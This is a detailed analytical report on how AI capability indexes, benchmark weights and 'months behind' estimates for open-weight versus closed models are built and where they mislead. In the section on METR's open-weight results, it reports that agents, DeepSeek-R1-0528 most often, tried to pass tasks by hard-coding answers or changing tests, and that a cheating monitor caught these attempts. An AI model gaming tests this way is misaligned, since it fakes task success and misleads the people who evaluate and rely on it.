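Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α depends on how widely the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. If the tasks are all about equally hard, a slightly better model can solve many more of them, so the slope is steep.

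Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. When a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore better separates models near that difficulty, but WeirdML remains useful over a much wider range of ECI scores.

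Ho and colleagues' original version of the index used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs had a score. The method can handle these gaps because the tests have models in common. If some models took both an old test and a new one, their scores show how much harder the new test is, which makes it possible to compare models that took only one of the two. A program searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimized the squared differences between predicted and actual scores.

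Many sets of values fit equally well, because the predicted scores stay the same if every capability and difficulty shifts by the same amount, or if they all double while the slopes halve. Epoch AI chooses one set by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It now also uses a Bayesian fit, which produces a range of plausible values for each model. The published ECI is the average of those values, reported with a 90% interval. The two anchor models have no interval because every other model's uncertainty is measured relative to them.

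Epoch AI corrects some scores before fitting. Its *Included benchmarks* lists 59 tests and explains two corrections. The first sets the score expected from random guessing to zero. On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing gets 25%, so a raw score of 62.5%, halfway between guessing and perfection, becomes 50%. The second accounts for faulty questions. Reviewers found errors in 43% of the problems in the main tiers of the first version of FrontierMath, so the highest possible score was 57%, and a raw score of 40% becomes about 70%.

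Epoch AI also takes each model's best score on each benchmark across reasoning settings and inference providers. This suits open-weight models, since a badly configured provider cannot lower their ECI. But the best of several noisy results tends to be too high. If a model's score has a standard error of three points, the best of five independent runs will be about 3.5 points above its true average. This gives models tested many times an advantage over models tested once.

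A model needs at least four corrected scores between 10% and 90% to enter the index. Scores outside that range are weak evidence of ability, for the same reason that scores on saturated tests are, but Epoch AI still uses them for models that qualify.

Some of the scores used in the ECI come from developers, who may have published only their best results. Epoch AI reduces this problem by running its own tests and adding independent leaderboards, which also report poor scores. It also warns that some evidence suggests developers of open-weight models optimise more for benchmarks than developers of closed models do. If so, the ECI overestimates open-weight models and understates their gap to closed models.

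### Weighted averages and human votes

Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index is simpler: a weighted average. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists four categories for version 5.0.1, each weighted at 25%.

| Category | Tests and weights |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench-AA 5%, GDP.pdf 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 15%, Terminal-Bench 4.0 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt (hard subset) 10% |
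| General | AA-Omniscience 15%, HLE-Diamond 10% |

The index is a weighted sum that anyone can check. Ten more points on FrontierCode add 1.5 points to the index, and ten more on AutomationBench-AA add 0.5. Readers who disagree with the weights can change them, which is much harder with a statistical fit.

However, an average gives equal credit for every ten-point gain on a test. Item response theory instead works with the odds of success, which are multiplied by about 3.4 when a score rises from 85% to 95%, but by only 1.5 when it rises from 45% to 55%.

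The category names can also mislead. Terminal-Bench-Science counts as science, but the model works at a command line, as in Terminal-Bench 4.0. These two tests and FrontierCode make up 40% of the index, so a model that is unusually good with code may score higher in two categories.

AA-Briefcase simulates office projects lasting several weeks. Language models judge the work against a checklist of requirements and compare it with other models' work, and the results are combined into an Elo rating. To include this rating in the average, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000. Because the test has a 15% weight, 100 Elo points are then worth 0.75 points on the index. With a divisor of 1,000, they would be worth 1.5. The divisor is not determined by the data, but it affects the test's influence on the index as much as the weight does.

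Averages are comparable only if they come from the same tests. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 44 and Kimi K2.6 at 43 under version 4.1 of its index, and neither score can be compared with one from version 5.0.1. For comparisons over several years, Artificial Analysis publishes a separate Progress Index, which it estimates with item response theory.

Human-preference rankings use people's votes instead of fixed answers. On Chatbot Arena, the best-known example, people type a request, see replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The mathematics is almost the same as before, except that the opponent's rating replaces the task's difficulty. A model 400 points ahead of another wins about ten votes for every one it loses.

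Such votes cover everyday requests that benchmark designers may not think of. But most voters cannot check a long proof or run a large program, so a confident wrong answer can win. The Decoder, citing a Stanford analysis of 2025, reports that 22 releases from five Chinese labs ranked above the best American open-weight model on the Arena. This is good evidence that people liked the Chinese models' replies, but weaker evidence that the models are better at difficult technical work.

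CAISI's "IRT-estimated Elo" scores can be confused with ratings based on votes, but CAISI calculates them from task results. Epoch AI leaves Elo-style tests such as WebDev Arena out of the ECI because the ECI's formula needs scores between 0 and 1.

### Do models have one general ability?

CAISI's scores and the ECI both rest on the assumption that a single number can describe a model. Decent evidence supports this. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs, where 1 means that both benchmarks rank the models in exactly the same order. The correlation was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. So models that are good at mathematics are usually good at coding too.

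Ho and colleagues also tested how well their index predicts METR's time horizons. They fitted the relationship on about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest. The index explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with 75% for GPQA-Diamond alone and a median of 62% for the 18 single benchmarks that had enough data. FrontierMath explained 97%, but with only about ten models. Nobody can repeat this test cleanly on the current ECI, because Epoch AI has since added METR's time horizons to its inputs.

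Both results come from data that covers several years. A model from 2026 beats a model from 2023 at almost everything, so such data will show high correlations even if today's models have quite different strengths. Epoch AI acknowledges this weakness in its correlations. Buyers usually choose between models released within a few months of each other, and the single ability may be a much poorer guide to that choice.

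Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* statistically removes general capability from the scores and finds that the largest remaining difference between models is a profile of strong coding and weak vision and mathematics, which is common among Anthropic's models. Ho and colleagues saw the same pattern in their prediction errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than expected from its overall capability, while several Claude models did worse than expected on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

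Researchers outside Epoch AI disagree about how many abilities there are. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two 2023 studies, in which Ilić found a single general factor and Burnell and colleagues found three: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. The number probably depends on the models and tests analysed. For example, a set of tests without images cannot reveal a separate visual ability.

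One response is to publish a score for each domain beside the general one. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index, then re-estimates the models' capabilities using only their mathematics or software scores. A model with a general ECI of 155 and a Math ECI of 160 does as well at mathematics as a typical model with a general ECI of 160. The general index has almost no cybersecurity tests, so Epoch AI adds 34 for its Cyber ECI.

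These domain scores can show which models are unusually strong in a field, but not which field is progressing faster, because Epoch AI scales them all to rise at the same overall pace. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) finds that most generations of Claude are better at software than their general ECI suggests. Claude's weakness in math may be fading, as Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both have Math ECIs within one point of their general ECIs.

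CAISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, had overall capability similar to that of GPT-5.2, but hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, a newer model. Someone assessing the danger of the release from its overall score would have underestimated it. Epoch AI points out that a highly specialised model can get a low general score and still be the best choice within its speciality.

### What the weights decide

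If models have different strengths, their ranking depends on how much each domain counts. CAISI's results for Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are a good example. The figures below are plain averages of the percentage scores on the nine benchmarks in CAISI's table.

| Domain | Benchmarks | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 1 | 46.0 | 32.0 |
| Software engineering | 2 | 69.5 | 59.0 |
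| Natural sciences | 2 | 81.5 | 82.0 |
| Abstract reasoning | 1 | 63.0 | 46.0 |
| Mathematics | 3 | 93.7 | 96.3 |

If each domain gets equal weight, Opus 4.6 leads by 7.7 points. If each benchmark gets equal weight, its lead shrinks to 4.8 points, because the three mathematics tests then make up a third of the total. On science and mathematics alone, DeepSeek V4 Pro leads by 1.6 points, a difference small enough to be noise.

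CAISI gave each of the five domains equal weight when it fitted its scores for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and divided that weight equally among the benchmarks within a domain. This stops a domain from counting for more because it has many tests. However, a domain with only one test relies heavily on that test. In the table above, ARC-AGI-2, the only test of abstract reasoning, has three times the weight of each of the three mathematics tests.

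The overall score also depends on what the evaluator counts as a domain. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, two months later, lists no abstract-reasoning test, and its overall fit used 15 benchmarks instead of 16. DeepSeek V4 Pro had trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 points on ARC-AGI-2, an abstract-reasoning test, which was one of its worst results. Removing such a test could change a model's score even if the model hasn't changed, so scores from the two reports are not comparable.

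The ECI has no fixed domain weights, so the balance between domains depends on which benchmarks are in the collection and how informative they are. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves and entering them separately would roughly double its weight, even though the questions are the same. They also suspect that their collection leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

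No set of weights is right for everyone, but some are easier to justify for a particular use. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* sets weights for individual professions according to how often each capability appears in the profession's work. Its finance and accounting index gives 30% to AA-Briefcase, twice that test's weight in the general index. An accountant would do better to start with that index than with the general one, and a cyber score would be more useful to a government that wants to know about hacking.

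### When only a few tests are available

Narrower scores are based on fewer tests, and new models often have very few results of any kind. For example, NIST estimated Kimi K3's overall cyber capability from ExploitBench alone, which has 41 tasks, while the other models' scores came from more tasks in more areas of hacking. On ExploitBench, a model receives a known weakness in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and has to turn it into an attack.

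ExploitBench has only 41 tasks, so chance can affect its scores considerably. If the tasks were pass-or-fail, a score of 32% would have a standard error of about seven percentage points, compared with less than three on a test of 285 tasks. ExploitBench's partial credit reduces the error somewhat. NIST's wider confidence interval for K3 accounts for the small number of tasks.

The interval does not measure how well K3 would do at other kinds of hacking, and a model that is good at attacking browsers could be bad at moving through a company's network. The result did have some outside support, since K3 reached step 17 on average in the 32-step network attack, where GLM-5.2 stalled at step 11.

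Small changes in set-up also matter more when there is nothing to average them out. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, but CAISI had reported 21.4% for GLM-5.2 two weeks earlier. The gap between GLM-5.2's two scores is nearly three times the standard error in the earlier report, so something about the runs or the scoring had probably changed. The gap is also about a third of K3's lead over GLM-5.2.

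ExploitBench gives credit for each stage of an attack, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker likes. K3 earned its 32% without reaching the last stage in any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models reached it in 20 on average.

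## What "months behind" means

Evaluators usually express the gap between open-weight and closed models in months. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, gives an exact rule for the calculation. Suppose an open-weight model comes out on date D and scores S on some index, and T is the first date on which any closed model had scored at least S. Then

lag = D − T

This is the backward-looking lag, or how long ago a closed model reached the open-weight model's score. The forward-looking lag is how long an open-weight model takes to match a given closed model. The two are equal once a match has happened, but the forward-looking lag for Claude Fable 5.2 is still unknown because no open-weight model has matched it.

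People who defend computer networks need the forward-looking version, but they can only guess at it from past lags. An average of past lags can be too short because it leaves out lags that haven't ended. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* gives an example from WeirdML, the set of unusual machine-learning problems. OpenAI's first reasoning models made a large advance on it in September 2024, and 11 months later no open-weight model had caught up. An average taken then would have left out one of the longest lags.

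A lag is also different from a gap in scores. In mid-June 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. If Anthropic had released a model that scored 70 the next day, the gap would have grown from 9 points to 19, but GLM-5.2's lag would have stayed the same.

### GLM-5.2: between three and seven months

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. The table shows the closed model that each evaluator found similar to GLM-5.2, with release dates from Epoch AI's database.

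| Measure | Similar closed model | Release date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 187 days (6.1 months) |
| CAISI, hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 131 days (4.3 months) |
| UK AISI, short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 131 days (4.3 months) |
| UK AISI, long network attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 204 days (6.7 months) |
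| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 103 days (3.4 months) |

Z.ai's own comparison with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 implies an even shorter lag, since Opus 4.7 was only two months old.

Some of the spread reflects real differences between skills. GLM-5.2 did better on short hacking tasks than on a long attack, although AISI has fewer simulated networks than short tasks to test models on, so it treats the long attack as weaker evidence. The rest arises partly because leading closed models come out weeks or months apart, so a tiny change in an open-weight model's score can change its lag by weeks or months. Suppose no closed model had beaten GPT-5.2 until Opus 4.6 arrived 56 days later. On 16 June, an open-weight model exactly level with GPT-5.2 would have been 187 days behind, but one that scored slightly higher would have been 131 days behind.

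### Averages over many models

Epoch AI smooths out these jumps by averaging. In October 2025 it measured the time between closed and open-weight models reaching the same ECI score, for every score both had reached since January 2023. The average was 3.5 months (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3), which Epoch AI rounds to three in its headline. The gap varied a lot over that period. The open-weight Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model before OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

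For its May 2026 estimate of four months, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May and found the latest date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. To test significance, it repeatedly drew random samples from its benchmark scores and recalculated the index each time. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up if that model beat the closed one in at least 5% of the recalculations.

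This is a generous test. If Epoch AI had required the open-weight model to have the higher ECI, the average would have been six months. Under that stricter rule, Kimi K2.6 was at least 153 days behind when it came out on 20 April 2026, because its ECI of 151.6 was below the 153.5 of Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released on 18 November 2025. By 28 May it was at least 191 days behind, although neither model had changed. A daily average of the lag includes this waiting time between open-weight releases, but the lag at release does not.

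The rise from three months to four is poor evidence that open-weight models are falling further behind, because Epoch AI had changed its method and four months lies well inside the earlier interval. AISI found that the gap in hacking shrank from 6–10 months for models released between January and September 2025 to 4–7 months in July 2026. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI had earlier estimated a gap of four to eight months, using other organisations' data.

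yaroslavvb finds a much larger improvement, from 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months recently. But the first figure is doubtful. It rests on an index on which Claude 3 Opus, from early 2024, scored at least as high as DeepSeek V3. On Epoch AI's index of October 2025, DeepSeek V3 was more than five points ahead of Claude 3 Opus, and the first closed models to reach its score came out in September 2024. The same rule then gives a lag of about 3.5 months.

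*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) warns against using a single set of benchmarks to compare models from different years, because every benchmark belongs to a particular era. yaroslavvb's chart scores much older models on an index built from the hard tests of 2026. Old models score so low on them that their order is unreliable, and a small error in the order can add many months to the estimated lag.

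### Newer models

The latest estimates cover about the same range as those for GLM-5.2. On 3 December 2026, Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed models and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Ergo scored only 14 points lower than Kimi, a gap that corresponds to almost three months.

Lags tend to be longer on specialised tests. In September, Epoch AI found that open-weight models were about seven months behind at working out from photographs how to assemble IKEA furniture. In October, Barry reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's Cyber ECI, GLM-5.3, had a score that closed models had reached 6–7 months earlier.

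That figure may include time that passed after the open-weight model's release. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe it as comparing today's best open-weight model with the closed models of 6–7 months ago. GLM-5.3 was not new in mid-October, since Cloutier and colleagues had discussed it on 21 August. If Epoch AI counted back from October, the lag at release was at least eight weeks shorter, or roughly four to five months.

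Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) take the forward-looking view in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Their employer, Anthropic, announced Claude Mythos Preview in April as the first model able to build sophisticated attacks from start to finish on its own. They write that GLM-5.3 also had strong abilities of this kind by late September, which puts the forward-looking lag for this skill at no more than about five months. However, they compare a type of ability and do not show that the two models are equally good at it. Anthropic also competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer.

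In July, AISI cautioned that its results could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in the spring. AISI's more direct comparison, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), reports that the open-weight K3.1 Pro now performs like Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new simulated networks. Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro in October and released its weights in November, so it trailed Mythos 5 by about four months at launch and five when the weights became available. AISI concludes that the gap between open-weight and closed models has stayed broadly the same since July.

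### Was DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind?

The estimates for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which DeepSeek released in April 2026, differ the most. CAISI found it similar to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. DeepSeek's own results put it level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. yaroslavvb's estimate of 2.2 months is close to DeepSeek's. AISI's results are closer to CAISI's. In AISI's tests, V4 Pro was five months behind on short hacking tasks. On the long network attack, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months old and not among the best closed models for hacking.

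CAISI's argument has four premises:

1. Its benchmarks are a fair sample of what models can do.
2. Five domains deserve equal weight.
3. Each model had an equal chance to show its ability.
4. Progress follows a straight line, so a difference in scores corresponds to a number of months.

Whether V4 Pro was two months behind or eight depends largely on whether three benchmarks belong in the comparison: ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles), PortBench (software) and CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking). CAISI names these as benchmarks that were missing from DeepSeek's report and on which V4 Pro did poorly. V4 Pro averages 40.7% on the three, and Opus 4.6 averages 56.3%. On the other six benchmarks in CAISI's table, V4 Pro is slightly ahead, with 87.8% against 87.2%.

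CAISI, an American government body, says it committed to its set of benchmarks in advance and did not select them by their results. This is a good safeguard against picking the most damaging scores afterwards. CAISI could still have chosen tests it expected Chinese models to fail, because an evaluator can often guess which skills a group of models lacks. However, DeepSeek's good results on the other six tests are only weak evidence that it had caught up. Both models score at least 90% on four of them, which leaves little room for a better model to score higher.

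The second premise gives the three disputed tests half the total weight. ARC-AGI-2 and CTF-Archive-Diamond get 20% each, because each is the only test of its domain in CAISI's table, and PortBench gets 10%. If every benchmark counted equally, the three would make up a third of the total, and V4 Pro would look closer to the closed models.

Equal weights are easy to defend as a default, since any other choice needs a reason. But the choice of domains can probably change a lag by months. CAISI no longer used ARC-AGI-2 when it evaluated GLM-5.2 in July. GLM-5.2 scored within about two points of V4 Pro on all seven software, science and mathematics tests, and seven points higher on CTF-Archive-Diamond. Yet CAISI found it similar to GPT-5.2, which is four months newer than GPT-5. GLM-5.2's higher hacking score may explain part of that difference, and the removal of ARC-AGI-2's puzzles may explain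 the rest.

On the third premise, CAISI tested V4 Pro with much the same set-up it later used for GLM-5.2, giving all models the same scaffold and token budget. This compares the models fairly under one set of conditions, but it could overestimate the lag if V4 Pro depends more than its rivals on a scaffold designed for it.

The same number of tokens can also cost very different amounts on different models. AISI estimates that one long network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, so a user could run V4 Pro about 71 times for the price of one Opus run. The extra attempts would narrow the gap for a user who can easily tell which one succeeded, but would not help with tasks that V4 Pro never solves.

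CAISI draws one trend line through the scores of the leading American models and another through those of the leading Chinese models, and finds that the American line is about eight months ahead. In its July report, CAISI used only models from o1 onwards that had beaten every earlier model from the same country.

Progress is less regular than a straight line. GPT-5 scored about 800 points on CAISI's scale in August 2025, Opus 4.6 scored 999 in February 2026, and GPT-5.5 scored 1260 in April. Scores rose by about 33 points a month between the first two models and 103 between the last two. A straight line from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 reaches 999 points in late November 2025, ten weeks before Opus 4.6 came out. If CAISI used that line to date an open-weight model with 999 points, the model would appear ten weeks further behind than in a direct comparison with Opus 4.6. CAISI's actual line uses more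 models, but the same problem can arise wherever progress speeds up or slows down.

This objection does little to weaken the result for V4 Pro, because CAISI also compared the model directly with GPT-5 and again found a gap of eight months. The lines are a less reliable guide to open-weight models in general because they compare countries, so an American open-weight model such as Ergo would count on the leading side.

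The most serious objection is that outsiders cannot check two of the data sets. CAISI built PortBench and keeps it private, and the ARC Prize Foundation does not publish the ARC-AGI-2 tasks that CAISI used. If some tasks are broken, or the grading favours a particular style of program, DeepSeek has no way to find out. Readers have to trust CAISI, and its parent department has used CAISI's findings to argue against Chinese AI.

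CAISI answers that keeping the tests secret protects them from contamination. It could still let an independent reviewer inspect the tasks without publishing them, which would address much of the objection.

Opus 4.6's lead over V4 Pro falls from 7.7 percentage points to 4.0 if both private tests are left out and the four remaining domains get equal weight. About half of the lead comes from tests that outsiders cannot check. Most of the rest comes from CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public.

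Evidence from outside CAISI also supports its view. AISI found lags closer to CAISI's figure than to DeepSeek's on its own hacking tests. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, notes that open-weight models in general were far behind on ARC-AGI-2 and on WeirdML, which has no connection to CAISI. V4 Pro was therefore probably more than two months behind on unfamiliar work. The eight-month figure is less secure, since another reasonable way of choosing or weighting the tests could shorten it considerably.

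### Contamination

Benchmark questions often spread to websites, papers and code repositories, where developers collect training data. A model that has seen the answers can repeat them without having the skill. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a benchmark's questions without having seen them, but 20% of the questions were in its training data and it gets all of those right. Its expected score is 0.8 × 60% + 20% = 68%. If closed models are gaining two points a month on that benchmark, the extra eight points make the model look four months less behind than it is.

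Contamination makes the lag look shorter when it affects open-weight models and longer when it affects closed ones. If it affects both equally, much of the error cancels out. Epoch AI thinks it affects open-weight models more, because they tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, so its own estimates of the lag may be too short.

Held-out benchmarks protect against memorised answers, but a developer can still train a model on tasks of the same kind. Lambert explains that developers now do much of their training in simulated work environments, where a program checks the result. Developers that can build or buy an environment resembling a benchmark can keep up on that benchmark without seeing its questions. Companies sell these environments to the leading American labs at very high prices, and later to the labs that follow, often Chinese ones, at a steep discount. Lambert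 expects this approach to work less well for fields such as law, accounting and healthcare, where training data is harder to get. He calls it naive to explain the success of Chinese models by overfitting to benchmarks alone. Models trained this way may have real skills, but their scores may overstate how broad those skills are.

Test questions are also easier to keep secret from the developers of open-weight models than from those of closed models. CAISI can run an open-weight model on its own servers, so the developer never receives the questions. To test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, it has to send the questions through cloud services. There is no sign that either company has trained on them, but if one did, closed models would gain an unfair advantage and the lag would look longer than it is.

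### Selective reporting

A developer can also make a model look better by choosing which results to publish. Suppose a new model scores three percentage points lower than a rival on average, but the difference varies between benchmarks with a standard deviation of six points. If the developer runs 30 benchmarks and publishes the 12 most favourable, the model will typically appear more than two points ahead.

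When developers of open-weight models do this, the lag looks too short. According to Lambert, they have a motive, because they want people to believe they are always close behind the best closed models. Closed developers have similar motives, and when they publish only their best scores, they seem to have reached each level earlier, which makes the lag look longer. An index that accepts developers' scores can contain both errors.

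But an unreported result is not always a bad one. Z.ai published no hacking benchmark results for GLM-5.2, even though CAISI found a shorter lag in hacking than in overall capability.

### Lucky scores and missing models

The first model to reach a score may have been lucky. Suppose five closed models would each average 67% on a test, with a standard error of three points. Each has about a 16% chance of scoring 70% or more, so the chance that at least one of them does is 58%. A single open-weight model with the same ability has only a 16% chance, so a closed model will probably appear to reach 70% first, even though all six are equally good.

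Lucky scores therefore make the lag look longer when closed models get them and shorter when open-weight models do. The first effect is stronger when evaluators test more closed models, as in this example. Epoch AI's rule about significant differences counteracts the first effect, because an open-weight model can count as caught up without matching a lucky score exactly.

Missing results can also make the lag look longer than it is. In October 2025, Epoch AI said its estimate of the current gap was probably too high because it did not yet have enough scores to include gpt-oss-120b and MiniMax-M2.

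Unreleased closed models have the opposite effect. A company may have a model at a certain level for months before outsiders can test it, so the date T in the formula is too late and the lag is too short. This matters when measuring how far DeepSeek is behind OpenAI as a developer, but less to a buyer, who cannot use an unreleased model.

Models with limited access are harder to classify. Anthropic at first gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations that defend important software. thezvi, in *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*, excludes such models, counts from public release dates and puts GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind. Including Mythos Preview would have widened the gap in scores but not changed the 3.4-month lag on the Artificial Analysis index, because GPT-5.4 had reached GLM-5.2's score a month before Mythos Preview appeared.

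Developers of open-weight models also delay releases, which makes the date D later and the lag longer. According to NIST, Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. A customer of Moonshot's service would measure the lag to the launch, while a defender worried about private copies would measure it to the release of the weights, making it up to 11 days longer.

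## Endurance: how to measure performance over long tasks

Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 under the title *Built for Long-Horizon Tasks*. People use "long-horizon" for four quantities: how long a task takes a skilled human, how many steps the model takes, how many tokens it uses, and how many hours it runs. These can differ greatly for the same task.

A model's running time can be much shorter or longer than the length of the tasks it can complete. GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds to solve a hacking task that would take an expert 12 hours, according to *Open AI GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos on Cyber Hacking*. Anthropic promoted Claude Opus 4 as able to work for about seven hours, but METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* lists an original estimate of 86 minutes for the length of task on which that model had an even chance of success. A run can last for hours because the work is hard, the provider is slow,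 or the agent keeps retrying the same fix. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives no running times because they vary so much between providers and agent set-ups.

A task with many steps may not be long in METR's sense. METR reserves "long" for work that people can't easily split, such as debugging a system where each fix reveals a new problem. It treats 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025), GPT-5 looked up and added 2,176 numbers in a single reply, but a group of people could divide such a list and combine their subtotals.

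Token counts depend on the model as well as the task. When METR tested DeepSeek's models in 2025, it allowed eight million tokens per run for R1, a reasoning model, and two million on the same tasks for V3, which answers without a long chain of reasoning.

### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced. It is how long humans take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

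METR first times hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who get roughly the same instructions and tools as the AI agents and are asked to finish as quickly as possible. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the completion times from successful attempts. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, while an ordinary average would be two and a half. METR uses estimates for tasks that have no reliable human times.

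An agent attempts each task six times, within token and time limits. A program scores the attempts, and reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated the scoring. METR also checks whether the agent had enough tokens.

The last stage is to fit a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success, p, from the human time, t. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write METR's original curve as

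ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

This is closely related to item response theory, with human time in place of an estimated difficulty. If t is in minutes, α is the log-odds of success on a one-minute task, and β is how much the log-odds fall each time the task doubles in length. At the 50% horizon the log-odds are zero, so

t₅₀ = 2^(α/β)

At 80% success the odds are 4 and the log-odds are ln 4 ≈ 1.386, which gives

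t₈₀ = 2^((α − 1.386)/β)

For DeepSeek-R1-0528, the May 2025 version of R1, METR published a 50% horizon of 31.2 minutes and an 80% horizon of 3.75 minutes. These imply α ≈ 2.25 and β ≈ 0.454, so each doubling of a task's length cuts the odds of success by about 36%. The curve predicts 71% success on eight-minute tasks, 39% on one-hour tasks and 21% on four-hour tasks.

A model can succeed on half its attempts at tasks of a given length even if its chance of success varies widely from task to task. METR originally estimated GPT-5's 50% time horizon at about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and three hours, it solved about a third on every attempt, failed about a third on every attempt, and had mixed results on the rest.

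The same variation makes "80% success" ambiguous. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* separates a model's chance of solving a task of average difficulty for its length from its chance of solving a random task of that length. Suppose a model always solves 70% of one-hour tasks and never solves the rest. It will always solve one of average difficulty, but has only a 70% chance of solving a random one, so an hour is within its 80% horizon under the first definition but not the second. A buyer who plans to give the model tasks of varying difficulty needs the second definition.

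A time horizon reflects skill as well as endurance. Tasks that take people longer often contain harder steps, so a model can fail a ten-hour task because it lacks one skill. To find out why a model has a short horizon, an evaluator has to look at where its runs failed.

### METR's results for open-weight models

In June 2025, METR published time horizons for six DeepSeek and Qwen models. The table also includes OpenAI's o3, a closed model that METR had already tested. All times are in minutes.

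| Model | 50% horizon | Interval | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 31 | 13–64 | 3.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 27 | 14–51 | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 23 | 11–42 | 5.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18 | 9–35 | 3.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 5.2 | 2.2–10.8 | 0.9 |
| Qwen2-72B | 2.2 | 0.7–4.7 | 0.4 |
| o3 (closed) | 92 | 46–169 | 20.4 |

METR ran each of six open-weight models eight times on 131 tasks and added results from a set of very short tasks. It spent only about one working day per model on elicitation, and it reached the models through OpenRouter, where hosting faults could have lowered the scores. It gave a score of zero to runs that its monitor flagged for cheating. After checking the most suspicious runs by hand, it counted 15 cheating attempts by R1-0528, the most of any model. The agents usually tried to hard-code answers that would pass the tests, or to change the tests.

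R1-0528 has the longest 50% horizon of the four DeepSeek models but the shortest 80% horizon. The intervals are wide enough that chance could explain this. The method may also have contributed, because one two-parameter curve has to fit both points. METR (2026) explained in a January note on the limits of time horizons that a model that improves on its hardest tasks can have a shorter 80% horizon as a result. Its new successes on long tasks flatten the curve, and the flatter curve crosses 80% at a shorter task length.

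The table probably also exaggerates how much better R1-0528 is than Qwen2.5-72B. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data for 26 AI systems without assuming a fixed relationship between a task's difficulty and the time it takes a human. They found that difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes, then rises steadily again. A model can therefore need much less improvement to extend its horizon from three minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Most of the gap between Qwen2.5-72B's five minutes and R1-0528's 31 falls within this flat range, while most of the gap between R1-0528 and o3 is above it.

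METR added the open-weight models gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 and Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. Its update log lists no other open-weight models through its last entry, dated 8 May 2026. The forum post *Some (over) simplified explanation to the METR anthropic article* notes that the data for METR's revised test suite contain no Chinese models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) mentions only closed models in covering METR's November update.

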